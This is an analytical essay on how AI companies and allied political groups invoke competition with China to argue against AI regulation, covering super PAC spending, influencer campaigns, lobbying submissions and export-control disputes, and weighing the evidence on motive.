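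Marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the WIRED article, learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited her to take part. An SM4 staff member told her the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". Excerpts from the article reproduced by The Tech Oversight Project include a sample script in which the speaker worries that China could take American jobs and get their children's personal data. The script ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

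The first creators' audiences were mostly left-leaning women interested in family and lifestyle. A briefing document shows that the group then wanted to reach left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle influencers. American Mission had used "defeat China" to appeal to Republican primary voters in Texas, so the network was using the same theme with very different audiences. Some creators refused the work because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle posts into political messages.

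Linke and another influencer, Uche Madson, labelled their posts as adverts but didn't name Build American AI, so viewers had little chance of knowing who was behind the videos. Neither answered WIRED's questions. The Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, says that a Republican operative replied on the campaign's behalf when WIRED asked about its left-leaning content. In a statement a month later, OpenAI didn't mention the influencers but said that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and shouldn't use "tactics like astroturfing" (disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion).

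These scripts are the best evidence that the network deliberately uses the China argument, because Build American AI supplied the lines itself. They are weaker evidence of its motive. The SM4 staff member said the aim was to make the public see China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans, but that is an agency's account of what its client wanted. Build American AI exists largely to promote federal rules over state ones, so it probably hoped that fear of China would make voters more receptive to that agenda. However, the sample script names no law, and a group that sincerely feared China could have written the same one.

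Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that over 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI. Other posts supported the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and one of the articles they promoted presented the sales as a way to ensure American AI dominance. The investigation doesn't show that Build American AI paid for the posts about chips, but it shows that influencers who were probably paid used the contest with China to justify selling it advanced technology. Build American AI's scripts, by contrast, warned of what would happen if China caught up.

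### Public First and the same argument

Public First, the rival network, started a few months after Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a requirement that developers of advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

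Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit couldn't spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

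Public First also has a disclosure gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and the public can't tell who provided that money. Anthropic's restriction also has limited practical effect, because a nonprofit that can fund its educational work with a restricted gift can spend more of its other money on elections.

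Candidates supported by Public First also talk about China. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent close to $150,000 backing Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat who proposed export controls on semiconductors to win the AI race with China and opposed preemption of state laws. The network's Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, who said she supported US dominance over China in AI and wanted uniform rules across the country. Her support for uniform rules seems closer to Leading the Future's position than to Public First's programme.

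As with Steinmann and Yarbrough, these positions are the candidates' own and aren't evidence that Public First's adverts invoke China. Still, opponents of regulation aren't the only people who use the China argument. Allred used it to support a restriction on the chip industry while defending the states' right to regulate AI developers.

### Where the money went

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a US House seat in New York. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

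Most of the money in the race was on Bores's side, although the race is sometimes described as the industry crushing a regulator. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. These amounts add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, but Public First was the bigger spender by either account. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so we can't conclude from the result that voters rejected regulation.

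Leading the Future may have cared more about warning other candidates than about who won the seat. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to others who might take a position on regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

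Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races when Sledge published the analysis on October 29. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That alone is 6 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats all cycle, so the final share spent on contested races was probably a little higher than 5 percent.

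Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to Fortune's tally. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed part of their success to anger over data centres. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

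The election results don't show whether the China argument worked with voters. Most of the adverts didn't mention AI, and nobody knows how many mentioned China. The Republicans who lost, including some whom Public First supported, were running in a good year for Democrats. Gober's primary win after the "defeat China" advert is no more informative, because American Mission had also told voters that he was a Trump conservative and paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. To isolate the effect of the China message, researchers could randomly assign voters to see otherwise identical adverts with or without it.

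Even a message that sways no voters could affect policy if the money behind it worries lawmakers. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at New York University's Brennan Center, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to an industry that had spent so heavily, and might be afraid to anger it. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, so it can still spend against lawmakers who oppose it. But if lawmakers gave way because they feared such spending, their votes would not show that they had accepted the argument about China.

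## What the industry says about China, and whether it shows motive

Companies' statements show China framing more directly than spending totals do. The main study of these statements is *When the Chips are Down*, by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors. The Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs has accepted it for publication. In May 2026 one of the co-authors drew on the study for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in Transformer, an AI policy publication that another co-author edits.

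The article traces how the industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote its policies, so every case in it is one where somebody used the argument. It gives no rule for choosing the cases and has no comparison group, such as regulations that companies fought without mentioning China. The cases can therefore show that several large companies use China framing, but not how often they use it or whether they use it more than anyone else in Washington.

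The article's author writes that some advocates are "true believers" while others want contracts, looser regulation or investment returns, but doesn't claim to settle the question of motive. Citing the research as proof that the China argument is a pretext goes further than the author did.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist, and it has close links with Anthropic. These ties might suggest a bias against companies that resist AI safety rules, but the article also criticises the race narrative behind President Biden's chip controls. It names CSET and RAND, two research organisations that the foundation funds, among those that appear to have shaped his administration's thinking.

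### Two campaigns against regulation

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

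China played a much smaller part in the firm's other arguments. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) listed seven objections, including the burden on startups, new legal liability and vague wording, but none mentioned China. The firm brought up China's progress only in its introduction and when it warned that developers might leave California. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an a16z partner's case against the bill, is mostly about startups and open-source software, and refers to "adversarial countries" without naming one.

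Critics of the campaign also focused on other claims. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely wrote that two false claims dominated the campaign: that developers would have to prove their models could never be misused, and that the bill would kill open-source AI. Fortune (2024) listed China last among the opponents' objections.

The record therefore suggests that a16z would have opposed SB 1047 regardless of China, and it doesn't support the claim that the firm relied mainly on China to fight the bill. According to the letter to Wiener, a16z's funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Most of the letter's objections would apply even if China had no AI industry. The warning about China could still be sincere, since people often have several reasons for opposing a law.

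The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, relies on the China argument much more heavily. Between February and June 2024 it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook adverts against AI regulation, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw them. Across more than 150 adverts, the group repeatedly argued that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. One advert described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The adverts didn't specify which legislation they opposed, so viewers could not check whether it would help China.

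In May 2025 the group spent a seven-figure sum on a television and online advert with the line "America can't lose this race to China" (Axios, 2025). Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has also used the argument against state laws, saying that rushing into "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead.

Meta gave American Edge $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The group received another $47.5 million in the 2021–22 fiscal year, but its legal structure lets it keep the source secret. When Transformer asked about the Facebook adverts, Kelly said that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that the campaign was meant to inform people about the threat.

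a16z's immediate aim was clearly to stop a bill, and American Edge's was to get people to lobby their representatives against regulation. Critics have to show that the campaigners used fear of China as an argument but were not motivated by it.

### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). Lehane signed the submission, and its five headings match the list that Axios reported he discussed at the White House that month. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal.

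The count is right. The words "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) appear 36 times, or 33 if phrases such as "CCP-led China" count once. "China" itself appears only three times.

| Part of the submission | References to China | Main context |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 19 | China's advantages, and four of the five proposals |
| Preemption | 1 | Economic espionage |
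| Export controls | 10 | Who may buy American AI, and bans on Chinese equipment |
| Copyright | 4 | Chinese developers' access to training data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Rival investment and alliances |
| Government adoption | 0 | None |

The claim about "every policy proposal" holds for the five headings but not for every measure under them. OpenAI connected government adoption to China only in the cover letter. It didn't mention China when it proposed digitising government records or letting people use education savings accounts to train as electricians. The section on export controls has by far the most references to China, but it would be hard to write about chip exports without them.

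OpenAI did explain how state laws might help China. It wrote in the cover letter that states could enforce their rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the rules would mainly burden American companies. It asked the government to protect companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on the security of advanced models, and gave SB 1047 as an example. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states, but it didn't estimate how many would pass, what they would cost, or how much they would narrow the American lead.

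Many of the other requests have little to do with avoiding regulation. OpenAI wanted tax credits, loans and government guarantees for AI infrastructure, and federal money for custom national security models. It also proposed requiring AI companies to provide computing power to public universities, which would impose a new obligation on OpenAI itself.

Other companies have also cited China when asking for public money. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, had an obvious financial interest in the warning, but it wanted more government involvement in AI.

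An older story about OpenAI is closer to direct evidence of motive. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's opinion, and Altman was asking for funding, not weaker rules.

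### The argument's earlier history

Technology companies used the China argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how industry and national security figures used the argument to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to call for public support for AI. AI Now is a research group that wants stronger regulation of large technology companies.

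In 2018 an Associated Press photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had brought to a congressional hearing. They included an answer in case anyone suggested breaking up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Zuckerberg also warned that consent requirements for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper describing House antitrust bills as a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to Big Tech.

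Facebook (now Meta) used the China argument against a break-up and privacy rules before American Edge used it against AI regulation. The conclusion stayed the same as the proposed law changed, so it looks as if the conclusion came first. This is probably the best circumstantial evidence of a pretext. Still, an executive who believed that strong American companies were the best defence against China would also have opposed each of these laws. Zuckerberg's notes don't settle the matter, because he prepared them for a public hearing and what he planned to say there may not be what he thought.

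AI Now points out that China has its own data protection rules and has taken antitrust action against companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Executives who knew this and still described China as unregulated would have been arguing in bad faith. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that Chinese technology companies were not going to be broken up. But the articles AI Now cites on China's antitrust campaign are from 2021 and 2022, so they don't show that she was misleading anyone.

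AI Now also gives examples of officials rejecting the industry's conclusion. In a 2021 executive order, the Biden administration said that tolerating monopolies at home was not the answer to foreign ones. The National Security Commission on AI, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, shared the worry about China but warned that the concentration of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness.

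### The disagreement over chip exports

AI companies also draw opposite conclusions from the contest with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls on chip exports and has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, has similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

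Congress is still deciding between these positions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, and argues that chip controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Lawmakers who want to beat China still have to judge whether a shortage of chips would slow Chinese developers for long or push China into making better chips.

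Each company's answer suits its business. Nvidia sells the chips that Chinese developers want, while Anthropic competes with those developers. Anthropic's support for export controls is evidence against the claim that AI companies use the China argument mainly to avoid regulation, because export controls are regulation. But the cost of chip controls falls mostly on chipmakers, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting the controls.

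Meta may come close to using the China argument only when it suits the company. It has funded American Edge's warnings about China, while the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that represents Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, has resisted tighter export controls. But a trade group's position may not match every member's, and Meta could sincerely agree with Sacks.

Motive is hard to infer from what people say about China, because sincere belief and self-interest lead them to say much the same things. If an executive who truly feared China would mention it in nine out of ten policy submissions, and one who only wanted lighter regulation would mention it in all ten, then a mention of China would raise the odds that a submission's author was cynical by only about 11 percent.

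Actions can be just as ambiguous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on winning the AI race. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone might start such a fund whether or not they believed the essay's argument.

Neither Transformer nor AI Now cites any internal messages in which executives dismissed the Chinese threat while promoting it in public.

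### How common the argument is in Washington

Politicians and policy experts make the same argument as the companies. In 2025, lawmakers who supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws said that a patchwork of laws would make it harder to compete with China, as Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told a House committee that European and state regulation would undercut efforts to stay ahead of China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything could get it done. If she is right, we should expect companies to mention China no matter what they want from the government.

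Public comments on the 2025 Action Plan could provide a baseline for how often submissions mention China. According to Just Security, Anthropic, Google, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the News/Media Alliance were among the others that responded to the same request as OpenAI. Researchers could count the references to China in each submission, adjust for length, and record which policy each reference supported. If civil society groups and news publishers mentioned China about as often as OpenAI did, OpenAI's 36 references would be weak evidence of its motives. OpenAI was also echoing the White House, since its submission opened by quoting Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance".

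Comparing companies with politicians is harder because the industry may have influenced how politicians talk. Transformer notes that several of Trump's AI officials came from technology companies or investment firms, including Sriram Krishnan from a16z and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI. But the argument also came from outside the industry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the "cold war" framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as crucial to national security. Transformer traces American fears of losing the race to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

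### Real competition and a covert campaign

The companies are right that China is a serious competitor. According to Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026), Stanford researchers reported in April 2026 that the best American model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 percent, down from a double-digit gap. Some critics of the race narrative accept that the technical gap is small. Food & Water Watch's *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026) says that China can develop language models almost as quickly as American companies. The environmental group objects that the two countries have different goals, with American companies pursuing AGI while China concentrates on robots and other products with AI in them.

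Transformer makes a similar point. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, although the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build it. The omission is a good reason to doubt that Beijing is racing towards AGI in the way some American executives describe. It's a weaker reason to doubt that the US and China are competing, since China could gain markets or military advantages with AI that falls well short of AGI.

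OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had also tried to influence the American debate about AI and that the company had banned. One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans on social media and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. The other produced posts criticising US tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology.

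OpenAI had an interest in the subject because it wanted the government to help build more data centres, but it didn't exaggerate the campaign's reach. In a passage Rosen quotes, it reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", meaning the posts had hardly spread. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also concluded that the campaigns didn't appear to have been effective. OpenAI added that the operation had tried to exploit existing public concerns about energy prices and the local effects of data centres.

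Before the report appeared, some people in the industry had already accused China of stirring up opposition. In May, Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push" against American data centres, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was "walking right into it" by calling for more regulation. The report gave such claims some support. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes on AI* (2026) that Republicans and supporters of AI would use the report to argue that foreigners were meddling in the debate.

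Rosen did so in July, in an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres, and he used the report to accuse them of giving China "unwitting assistance". He described China as an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate, but conceded near the end that the campaign seemed to have had little effect. Nothing he quoted from OpenAI's report connected either politician to the fake accounts.

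The investor Kevin O'Leary went further and said that China was funding the movement against data centres. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for the moratorium, called the claim false and said Fox News had retracted its coverage of it. The group's reply doesn't mention OpenAI's findings, which were about social media posts rather than payments to activists.
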